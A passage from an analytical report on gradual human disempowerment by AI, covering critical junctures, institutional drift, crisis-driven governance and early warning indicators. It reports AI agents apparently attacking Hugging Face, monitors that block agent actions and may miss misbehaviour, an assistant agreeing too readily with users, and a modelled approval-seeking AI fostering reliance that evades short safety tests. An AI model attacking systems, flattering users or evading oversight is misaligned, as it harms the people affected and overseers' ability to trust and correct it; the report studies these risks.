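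The two accounts imply different timing. If earlier conditions matter most, a country should strengthen its courts, unions and elections before AI has had much effect, because good decisions during a crisis won't make up for weak institutions. If leaders' choices matter most, the country could wait longer, provided that capable people with a workable plan were in office when a crisis came.

One historical case gives some support to the second view. Capoccia cites Thomas Ertman's study of the 1832 Reform Act, which changed how Britain elected its Parliament. Demand for reform had existed since the mid-eighteenth century, growing in times of economic distress and shrinking during prosperity or a national emergency. Ertman attributes the reform to a few years of political manoeuvring, including personal choices by the politicians Peel and Wellington. But if people demand reform mainly when times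 are bad, gradual disempowerment that makes them richer may never produce much demand for reform.

The Black Death also differs from AI in its effect on labour. Plague made workers scarce, so surviving peasants could demand more, whereas AI could make clerical labour abundant. Western Europe's institutions let workers benefit from that scarcity, but similar institutions might only limit the damage if AI weakens workers' position. The case supports the claim that institutions can change the outcome of a shock, but it doesn't show that the people of any country would become more powerful as a result of AI.

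Nagar and Eaves give a smaller example from AI. A 2024 study found that American social media platforms removed deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) if someone reported them as copyright violations, but not if someone reported them as privacy violations. American law already gave the platforms a reason to act on copyright complaints. China had passed rules specifically against deepfakes in 2022, though officials often applied them poorly. Nagar and Eaves expect countries to diverge most if AI improves quickly and stays in few hands.

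They also say that AI will certainly present a critical juncture if it keeps improving as fast as it has in the past three years. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's definition better than Capoccia and Kelemen's, because AI may disrupt the balance of power through millions of small decisions over several decades. Those decisions could together bring institutions to a tipping point without ever giving leaders a short period of unusual freedom to act.

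### Change without a juncture

Some institutions change completely without any decisive moment. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* argues that slow, piecemeal changes can matter as much as sudden ones. Its example is the British House of Lords, which grew out of informal consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century. By the early nineteenth century, its members inherited their seats and it was central to British politics. It survived into the democratic era, but later governments reduced its powers and replaced most hereditary members with appointed ones.

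Political scientists distinguish several kinds of gradual change, all of which could reduce human influence. In layering, people add new rules to old ones. For example, a welfare ministry might keep its caseworkers but give them software that recommends decisions. It might later require caseworkers to explain in writing why they disagree with the software, and then give each of them a daily target for closing claims. Each addition has a sensible purpose, but together they make it much easier to agree with the software than to overrule it.

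In conversion, people use an existing institution for a new purpose. An appeals board that once heard claimants in person might come to check only whether the software received the correct data. Its name, its members and the law that created it would stay the same.

Drift occurs when rules stay the same while circumstances change. A law that requires loan officers to examine every application can remain in force while the officers start signing software recommendations without reading them. The legislature never voted to take the decision away from the officers, so it had no occasion to debate the change.

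Capoccia acknowledges that critical junctures have no place in explaining such changes. Researchers who study gradual change see institutions as places where groups continually fight to bend the rules in their favour. If they are right, the conclusion that no moment is good for acting looks too pessimistic, because people can also correct an institution a little at a time. The caseworkers' union could negotiate away the demand for written reasons, or a judge could rule that signing a recommendation does not count as examining the application.

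Small corrections help only if they keep pace with small losses, and the union would lose its bargaining power as the ministry replaced its members.

The two patterns can also occur together. A welfare system might change slowly for twenty years, until a crisis leads parliament to redesign it around the software that caseworkers have come to rely on. Capoccia concludes that researchers still need a better theory of when institutions stay fixed between junctures and when they change continuously. Until they have one, nobody can say with confidence which pattern AI will follow, so a strategy that depends entirely on a juncture occurring is risky.

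### Recognizing a juncture while it lasts

A critical juncture is hard to identify at the time because it is defined partly by its lasting effects. People living through one can see whether leaders have more freedom than usual, for example when groups that normally block reform have gone quiet or ministers are discussing options they dismissed a year earlier. But they can't know whether the decision will still constrain anyone in fifty years.

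Capoccia advises historians to find out who made the important decisions, which alternatives were really available and how close the leaders came to choosing one. A parliamentary committee could ask the same questions while events are still under way. Finding three different AI laws that each had a realistic chance of passing would give it some evidence of a juncture, but a single weak proposal would be reason for doubt, even if politicians had made many speeches.

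The widespread impression that time is running out is much weaker evidence. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, draws on ten scenarios of AI's future to argue that the chance to shape AI's effects is rapidly narrowing. It gives no date for when that chance will end and no way to tell that it has ended. A steadily shrinking chance is also closer to entrenchment than to a critical juncture, which begins when constraints relax and ends when they return.

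The think tank also warns that the EU's AI Act may have come too soon and could commit institutions to an approach that doesn't suit the way AI develops. Together, the two warnings leave legislators facing the Collingridge dilemma.

Recognizing a juncture doesn't guarantee control over it either. Capoccia describes research by Stathis Kalyvas on the Catholic political parties that emerged in Western Europe in the late nineteenth century. Neither the Church nor conservative politicians wanted such parties, but the moves both made against anticlerical liberals produced them, and the parties remained important throughout the twentieth century. Governments and AI companies could likewise settle into an arrangement that none of them intended and that reduces everyone's influence.

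### Whether a crisis would make global rules possible

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis. When they published it in March 2026, they saw little chance of binding international rules. The United States and China each wanted an advantage over the other, smaller powers feared losing access to the technology, and companies had far more money and information than the agencies meant to supervise them. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, began with £100 million for two years, less than the major companies spend in a week, according to the study.

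A crisis could change this by making inaction more damaging than cooperation. Leaders would have less time to argue, and opponents would find it harder to block them. Wilkinson and colleagues compare three past crises to see when this works.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in several major economies at about the same time, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Regulators understood how the trouble spread from bank to bank, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed. Governments created the Financial Stability Board from an earlier forum and agreed on stricter capital requirements for banks, known as Basel III. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

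In May 2017, the WannaCry malware locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it. Britain centralized its response to cyber crises after the attack. Internationally, the attack helped clarify which targets states should not attack, but it produced few new arrangements because no institution had the authority to create them.

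COVID-19 did far more damage and led to less cooperation. Officially reported deaths exceed 7 million, and estimates of total excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines, while many citizens distrusted the experts. The World Health Organization could not compel anyone to cooperate. The later Pandemic Agreement leaves important commitments, such as fair access to vaccines, either voluntary or undefined.

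From these cases Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if:

- the harm is clear and hard to deny;
- it affects all the major powers about equally;
- it occurs in a field whose experts people already trust;
- organizations that can coordinate a response already exist.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing for such a crisis, though they call this a second-best approach and say they don't want one to happen. Besides drafting agreements in advance, governments should give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and the money to perform it. Developers should build in ways to shut their models down. Officials from rival countries should have direct lines to one another, and companies should share more information about failures.

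Three cases can illustrate their argument but can't show how often crises lead to good rules. Their material also contains a partial counterexample. Diplomats had drafted limits on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, years before governments agreed to them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The draft was useful because political support eventually grew, even without a sudden disaster like a banking collapse. Preparation may therefore be useful even if no crisis comes.

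Crises also tend to favour whoever has a plan ready, whether or not the plan is good. Mark Blyth, whose research Capoccia describes, argues that during the Great Depression and the economic troubles of the 1970s, powerful groups had to persuade others what kind of crisis they were in before they could offer new institutions as the solution. Governments did this most successfully in the 1930s, and businesses in the 1970s. After an AI disaster, the companies that built the systems would have the most information about what went wrong, the most staff to draft proposals and a strong interest in describing the failure as a technical fault.

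Speed is also a problem, because a legislature that writes a law in three weeks has little time to hear from the people it will affect, and emergency powers may outlast the emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues note that critics accused the response to the financial crisis of entrenching the power of regulators and technical experts, and they want courts and parliaments to supervise any emergency powers over AI. Even with that supervision, a crisis is useful for passing rules because fewer people can block a decision, which means fewer people have influence.

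The most serious limitation is that gradual disempowerment may never produce a crisis. A slow loss of influence satisfies none of the four conditions well. People could deny the harm for decades, and some governments would gain power from it. No established profession measures human influence the way economists measure bank capital, and no international body is responsible for protecting it. The study's closest comparison may be climate change, a crisis that Wilkinson and colleagues say has so far produced inadequate commitments.

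An acute failure could still reveal a gradual loss. Wilkinson and colleagues mention that several major AI providers might fail at once and bring down the banks, hospitals and food distributors that depend on them. Suppose such a failure lasted a week, and welfare offices couldn't pay anyone because they no longer employed people who knew how to process a claim. Dependence that had built up unnoticed for years would become obvious in a few days. But the government might respond by paying for a backup AI provider instead of hiring caseworkers. That would prevent another interruption but leave people with no more influence than before.

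### From the Hugging Face breach to the White House accord

Events since July 2026 give an early indication of how politicians respond to an acute AI incident. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack, according to a report covered in AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026).

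AI companies soon asked for restraints on themselves. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) that on 9 September OpenAI had called for national regulation. Three days later Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

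The US government was less willing to limit AI. Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026) that President Trump had rejected limits other than the president himself. On 29 September, however, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

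Four days before the signing, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, along with a broader dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel resembles the direct lines that Wilkinson and colleagues recommended in March. The announcement came out of a summit that also covered trade and military matters, so the breach may have had little influence on it.

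Most of these measures address dangerous behaviour by the most capable AI systems. An external auditor might check whether a company can control its agents, but would have no reason to ask how many welfare decisions a ministry has handed to those agents. The channel with China could help two governments avoid a misunderstanding after an attack, but it would not affect whether either government still needs its citizens. Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of progress comes closest to addressing the loss of human influence. Slower progress would give legislatures and workers more time to adapt, though it would not restrict the use of existing systems.

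The breach met only some of the conditions for lasting international rules. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part in it, and cybersecurity has trusted experts. But the harm fell mainly on one company rather than equally on the major powers, which makes the case more like WannaCry than the financial crisis. So far the breach has led to a domestic accord and a new diplomatic channel but no binding international rules, which is roughly what that comparison would suggest.

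By early October it was too soon to call the period a critical juncture. The companies' requests for regulation suggest that their resistance, a common obstacle, had weakened, but the president's opposition to binding limits had not. The accord could also help close the policy window if legislators conclude that it has dealt with the problem. Capoccia's review gives a reason to doubt that the accord would last. He cites Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, who found that where governments often overturn rules or fail to enforce them, people don't invest in the skills and organizations that would make those rules hard to abandon. Companies that expect the accord to be forgotten likewise have little reason to reorganize around it.

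Measures more closely connected to human influence had a different history. Nagar and Eaves describe a letter, written before the breach, in which US senators from both parties asked for better federal data on how AI affects workers. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called on 14 September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...* (September 2026). Such a bill could cover how public bodies use AI as well as how companies build it. But the government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026), published a week earlier, listed no bill on the most advanced AI.

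The EU had already legislated for human oversight of high-risk AI systems in its AI Act, including many that employers use to choose staff and public bodies use to decide who receives benefits. On 27 July, two weeks after the breach, an amending law took effect that postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Legislators had prepared the law before the breach, so it was not a response, but it fits the pattern Schiff describes, in which legislators address a specific and shocking harm within months and delay requirements to keep people involved in ordinary decisions.

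## Early warning indicators

An early warning indicator is a measurement that changes while there is still time to act against a harm. A government with a reliable indicator could let people use AI freely while the measurement stayed low, and restrict its use before the effects became too difficult to reverse. This would ease both halves of the dilemma. Researchers and AI companies have proposed many indicators, but the ones governments trust most tend to change late, and hardly anyone collects data on those that would change early.

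### What an indicator has to do

An indicator has to track human influence, not just AI use. Suppose two councils use the same software to allocate flats. Housing officers at one change one recommendation in eight, while nobody at the other has changed any for two years. A survey of AI use would count the two councils alike. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report has a similar limit. It estimates how much of each occupation the company's AI model, Claude, can perform, accounting for each task's importance and Claude's success rate. Data entry keyers score highly, but the score doesn't show whether a person still decides what the keyers' employer does with the data.

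However accurate the indicator is, it also has to change early enough for the government to respond. Suppose a ministry publishes its figures a year late, parliament takes two years to accept that there is a problem and three to pass a law, and training new caseworkers takes another four. The indicator then has to change at least ten years before the ministry loses the last people who could do the training.

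Without a threshold, officials can treat each change as too small to matter. With a low threshold, they detect more harmful cases but also get more false alarms. In the earlier worked example, preparing and waiting was better than acting at once only if the evidence revealed more than 74 percent of harmful cases. Nobody knows where the thresholds for gradual disempowerment lie, and Kulveit and colleagues list this among the basic open questions.

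People will also try to manipulate any number that affects their budgets or careers. If a ministry has to show that its officials overrule 5 percent of the software's recommendations, managers can tell them to overrule trivial ones. Subramanyam Sahoo describes a subtler problem, "legitimacy laundering", in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. An institution keeps a public register of objections to its AI's decisions, and citizens take the register as proof that someone listens. But the auditors who review the objections are AI systems too, and almost no objection succeeds. The number of successful objections is therefore a better indicator than the number filed.

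Finally, someone with the power to act has to believe the measurement. A company's figures about itself may fail to persuade a legislature even if they are honest, and a minister who has promised savings from AI may be unwilling to believe figures from any source. Official statistics would carry more weight, but according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep pace with the technology.

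### Lost influence and lost reversibility

A leading indicator changes before the harm, and a lagging indicator changes after it. For example, if a tax agency stops hiring trainees, that is a leading indicator that it will depend on software, while being unable to collect taxes during a software failure is a lagging one.

Indicators also differ in whether they measure the influence people have lost or their ability to get it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (a great deal). A low score describes only one moment, so it doesn't show whether people could recover what they lost. A country that scored 0.3 but still had trained officials and independent courts might therefore be in less danger than one that scored 0.6 and had neither. Because the score is an average, it also doesn't show who holds the influence or which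 decisions people can still contest.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. The word "reset" suggests testing whether people can still change direction, as well as counting the decisions they make today. The paper also attributes humanity's resilience to having many parts that don't fail in the same way. A government could measure this diversity by recording which AI model each public office relies on. If 90 percent of benefits offices used the same model, a single fault could affect nearly all of them, and few offices would have a different system that the others could copy.

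The source of a state's revenue is another possible measure of reversibility, since a state funded by AI profits, like one funded by oil, depends less on its citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges legislatures to tax AI before governments lose their reason to do so. Finance ministries already publish how much revenue comes from taxes on work, so the figure would be easy to obtain and fairly hard to falsify.

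A falling share of government revenue from work would show that citizens were losing leverage, but not how the state would treat them. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman rely largely on oil revenue but have spent heavily on public services. Most of their citizens do not live in abject poverty, although *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* makes that claim about both countries and Venezuela.

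### The metrics of Kulveit and colleagues

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate metrics for the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they want to measure AI's share of national income separately from labour's and capital's. AI's share would be hard to calculate. If a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract that AI drafted in a minute and a lawyer checked for an hour, statisticians would have to decide how much of the $1,000 to attribute to the AI.

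"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes two economic metrics that measure AI's influence more directly: the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the amount AI spends without supervision. A bank could count the payments that no person approved. Decisions would be harder to classify, because a board might formally approve a merger after AI had chosen the target, estimated the price and written the arguments in favour.

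For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely consumed content humans create, how many people have close relationships with AI, and how deep those relationships are. Authorship is a doubtful measure of influence. Someone might write every word of a video script but choose each subject because a recommendation system promotes it. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest testing whether AI can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent new ideologies. These tests could give early warning, because a model may have these abilities before many people use it.

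"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking AI's role in the courts, policymaking and the security services, as well as the complexity of legislation, which indicates whether people can still understand the law. Complexity is an ambiguous indicator, since tax codes became long and obscure without AI, and a ministry could use AI to write a simpler one. Another of the paper's political metrics, how well elections and other democratic mechanisms influence what the state does, comes closest to measuring citizens' power over the state, but it changes slowly and can take many years of data to measure. Gilens and Page used survey questions from two decades to study whether American policy follows citizens' wishes.

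Kulveit and colleagues also want to know how much AI contributes to activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying. Automated firms writing most of the submissions to a financial regulator would be an early sign that people's loss of economic influence was about to reduce their political influence too.

### Whether officials can still disagree

Sahoo proposes five signs that an institution is losing its capacity to question AI:

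- people take longer and longer to decide compared with AI;
- policy experts who work on prevention leave their jobs sooner;
- institutions find it harder to coordinate without AI;
- people challenge AI's recommendations less often;
- policy drifts towards aims that no group of citizens has endorsed.

He gives no measurements of them, and several would need changes before anyone could rely on them. For example, if software that took one second to reach a decision now takes a tenth of a second, the gap in decision speed between people and AI grows tenfold, even though nobody has lost influence. The time an official spends on each case would be more informative. An official who approves 300 recommendations an hour has an average of 12 seconds for each.

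Average tenure can also be misleading, because it falls when an agency hires 100 trainees to rebuild its expertise. The number of people qualified to train others would be a better indicator, and most personnel departments could count them from their own records.

The rate at which officials challenge AI is the most direct of Sahoo's measures, but a fall from, say, 8 percent of recommendations overruled to 2 percent could mean either that the software has improved or that officials have stopped checking. An agency could find out which by planting errors, for example 200 wrong recommendations each year, and correcting them before they affect anyone. If officials caught 160 of them last year and 60 this year, they have become worse at supervising the software, however good the software is.

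Even this test would miss rare acts of judgment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose duty in September 1983 was to report incoming missiles to his superiors. When the warning system indicated five American missiles, he distrusted it and declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. A record of how often officers overruled the system on ordinary days could not have shown whether one of them would overrule it that day.

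### Labour's share of income and the youngest workers

Labour's share of national income meets several of the criteria. Governments have published it for decades, economists trust it, and a single company would struggle to manipulate it. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received around 60 percent of US national income for more than a century.

Labor's share of income can show that workers are receiving a smaller portion of the total even as their incomes rise. However, the share could also fall because of higher rents or weaker unions, so economists might argue for years about how much of the fall AI had caused. By the time they agreed, firms might already have lost the people who knew how to do the work without AI.

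Employment among young workers could change sooner, because a firm can stop hiring before it dismisses anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. A fall in hiring would also be a sign that the shift to AI is becoming harder to reverse, since an agency that hires no junior auditors today will struggle to find senior ones in fifteen years.

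In the latest American evidence, published in August 2026 as *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This gap is compatible with the "No Widespread Displacement" in the title. If workers of that age hold 5 percent of the jobs in an occupation, a 19 percent fall in their employment reduces the total by less than 1 percent, which an economist who examined only the total would barely notice.

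The gap may have opened because firms gave junior work to AI, but higher interest rates and the end of the software hiring boom could have hurt the same young people. Some of them may also have found equally good work elsewhere. The gap is a good reason to ask employers why they are hiring fewer beginners, but it doesn't yet show that people are losing influence.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

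The measurement that has changed fastest is an index Anthropic published on 17 September 2026, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

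According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them.

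Anthropic therefore used its own AI to evaluate its AI. The ratings could be accurate, but a shared misunderstanding of what counts as "leading" would affect both steps. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators. Surveying staff would not solve the problem either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers. METR also warned that AI could speed up research considerably before it automates all of it. A government that waited for some work to reach level 5 could miss most of the acceleration.

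Anthropic's figures on oversight are a better indicator of how much influence people keep over Claude's work than the share of work that Claude leads. A supervisor who understands what Claude is doing and often redirects it has more influence than one who approves everything, even if Claude leads the same share of the work in both cases. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those went to people.

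*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that human oversight is weaker when monitors select which transcripts people review, and predicts that it will weaken further as companies give AI more abstract tasks. Reviewing only a few transcripts by hand isn't necessarily a failure, since airport staff don't search every bag by hand either. But if the monitors miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, it won't appear in the transcripts they select. Having people review a random sample as well could reveal what the monitors missed.

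OpenAI says its figures on research automation are relatively easy to measure but can be hard to interpret. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had more computing power. As AI takes over the easier tasks, the remaining ones take up more of the researchers' time and hold back progress. A company could therefore automate most of its tasks without speeding up its research much, and people could still control the few decisions that determine its direction.

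These figures also cover only the companies that build AI. They could warn a government that more capable systems will arrive sooner than it expected, but they don't show whether people or AI systems decide welfare claims. Outsiders can't collect them either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

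### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and two colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, which measures influence more directly than any of these figures. It examines whether conversations with an AI assistant could distort what people believe, value or do. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes the assistant, when they wrote it.

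Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about forests than they really do, or write a public comment for them that misstates their opinion.

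The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a delusion about a government plot, or a user might say they trusted only the assistant's ethical guidance.

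Claude Opus 4.5 also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. To protect users' privacy, the researchers studied AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

The researchers compared the automatic ratings with human ones and found that more than 95 percent were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the right answer except in severe cases, which are rare in ordinary use. The first step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to the second. The researchers warn against treating the results as precise.

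Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. These rates would still affect many people, since 0.076 percent of 100 million conversations a day is 76,000.

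Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. The assistant seldom invented falsehoods. More often it agreed too readily with what users already believed, and many of them kept asking for confirmation.

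The researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it continued over several months. It also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain it. One other possible explanation is that the models made fewer simple mistakes, so complaints about mistakes became rarer and personal conversations made up more of the sample.

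The study mainly measures potential harm because a transcript rarely reveals a person's real values. Someone who sends her partner a message that Claude wrote may have found exactly the words she wanted, or may regret them the next day. The researchers compare this potential with a doctor's power over a patient, which can lead to harm but usually doesn't. They also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as users expressing regret or acting on false beliefs. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but no evidence of distorted value judgments. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so, and people with distorted beliefs may not know it.

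User satisfaction would be a poor warning sign of disempowerment. People rated conversations more positively than average when the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe, and also when they had adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell only when the transcript showed that people had acted against their values or let the AI make value judgments for them. A company that tracked only user approval could therefore mistake growing disempowerment for an improvement in its product.

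*Who's in Charge?* also leaves out much of gradual disempowerment. It concerns individuals, so it can't show whether voters or workers are losing influence as a group. Its definition also deliberately excludes the loss of skills that people don't need to understand the world or act on their values, such as navigating by the stars. But losing some of these skills would matter a great deal for reversibility. For example, a caseworker might hold accurate beliefs and act on her own values, yet have forgotten how to assess a claim without software.

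Another limit is that the researchers examined each conversation separately. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows mathematically why this could miss growing dependence. In his model, ε is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice, and it changes as follows:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) × ε(t) + η × (1 − ε(t))

Here η measures how much each message increases reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.05 and δ is 0.02, someone who begins by following none of the advice will follow 37 percent of it after ten messages and 63 percent after thirty, though no single message adds more than 5 percentage points. A message can increase reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway, so a check for harmful advice would not flag it.

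In one of Oberman's examples, an AI that seeks approval gains from encouraging reliance in sessions of sixteen messages but not in sessions of fifteen, so a safety test with fifteen messages would miss the behaviour. He calls the equation behind this example a caricature, and it omits people who use advice to form their own plans. It still gives researchers a good reason to follow the same people for months, with their consent, and test whether they can manage without the assistant.

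### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a general warning sign that would work even when they don't fully understand a system. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern scientists call critical slowing down. Marten Scheffer and colleagues made the idea widely known in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009).

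Suppose a benefits office normally has 1,000 unprocessed claims, and a public holiday adds another 200. If the office has plenty of staff, it might clear half of the remaining excess each week, leaving about 6 extra claims after five weeks. If it has barely enough staff, it might clear only 10 percent each week, leaving about 118. An outsider who saw only the backlog could tell from the slower recovery that the office with barely enough staff was closer to being overwhelmed.

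The fraction that remains from one week to the next is the lag-one autocorrelation, r. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) defines it as the correlation between values one time step apart. Slow recovery also makes the backlog vary more, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. If the random disturbances each week have variance s², the variance V of the backlog settles where

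V = r²V + s², so V = s²/(1 − r²)

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance from 1.33s² to 5.26s², almost four times as much.

An institution losing its expertise could behave this way. In the version of Sahoo's model with an added term for hiring and training, r equals 1 − g + L, where g is the strength of rebuilding and L is the fraction of capacity lost each year. With g at 0.25, raising L from 0.05 to 0.17 raises r from 0.80 to 0.92. Five years after a small shock, about a third of the damage would remain in the first case and two thirds in the second. Sahoo's original equation could not produce this warning because it has no stable level above zero to which capacity could return.

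Gradual disempowerment may never involve a tipping point of this kind. A tax agency that loses 20 auditors every year drifts steadily and doesn't return to a normal level between losses. A steady trend also makes neighbouring years resemble each other, which raises autocorrelation for reasons unrelated to recovery. Researchers can subtract the trend first, but *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of the field, notes that the results may depend on how they do this and on how many years they examine at a time.

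The method is even weaker when the record is short. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), a study of the ocean currents that carry warm water north, found that at one stage detecting a rise in autocorrelation would take about 75 years of data. Statistics on AI's role in public decisions would cover only a few years. Even with twenty annual figures and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9.

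The size of the disturbances can also change. If they double in size while r stays at 0.5, the variance rises from 1.33s² to 5.33s², almost the same rise that slower recovery would cause. If they halve while r increases to 0.9, the variance hardly changes and the warning disappears. AI could plausibly enlarge the disturbances by flooding an office with automated claims, or shrink them by reducing its ordinary mistakes.

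The signal can also be missing or reversed before a change, so the absence of a warning is no evidence of safety. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that researchers may miss the slowing if they observe the wrong part of a system, because its stable parts mask the unstable one. A ministry that monitored payment errors might see nothing unusual while its training programme collapsed. Watson's *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes systems in which variance and autocorrelation fall before a change.

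False alarms are just as serious. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) explains that researchers who study only systems that collapsed will tend to find warning signs even when the collapse happened by chance. A run of bad luck moves the system away from its normal state, which raises variance and autocorrelation just before the collapse. Capoccia's warning against studying only the democracies that failed applies here.

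*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) tested early warning signals, including variance, on simulated data in conditions that favoured them. When the researchers set the variance signal to detect 90 percent of approaching transitions, about half of the stable systems also set it off. If 100 of a country's 1,000 public agencies were close to losing their ability to work without AI, a signal with the same error rates would flag 90 of them and about 450 of the other 900, so only about one in six flagged agencies would be close to losing that ability.

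That many false alarms could still be acceptable if an alarm led to an inexpensive response. *Early warning signals* points out that many false alarms may be worth tolerating when a missed collapse would do far more harm. Inspecting 540 agencies to find 90 might be worthwhile, but forcing all 540 to stop using AI would not be.

### Which warnings could come in time

The candidates differ most in how soon they would change and in how much anyone could conclude from them by October 2026.

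| Measurement | Possible warning | Likely timing | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led research at Anthropic | More capable AI will arrive sooner | Early | Rose from under 1% to 26% in six months |
| Disempowerment potential in conversations | Individuals defer too much to AI | Early | Rose during 2025, for unknown reasons |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Fewer future experts | Early | 19% employment gap in the US, cause uncertain |
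| Planted errors caught; people able to train others | Institutions can't overrule or replace AI | Early | Possible to collect, but no general figures |
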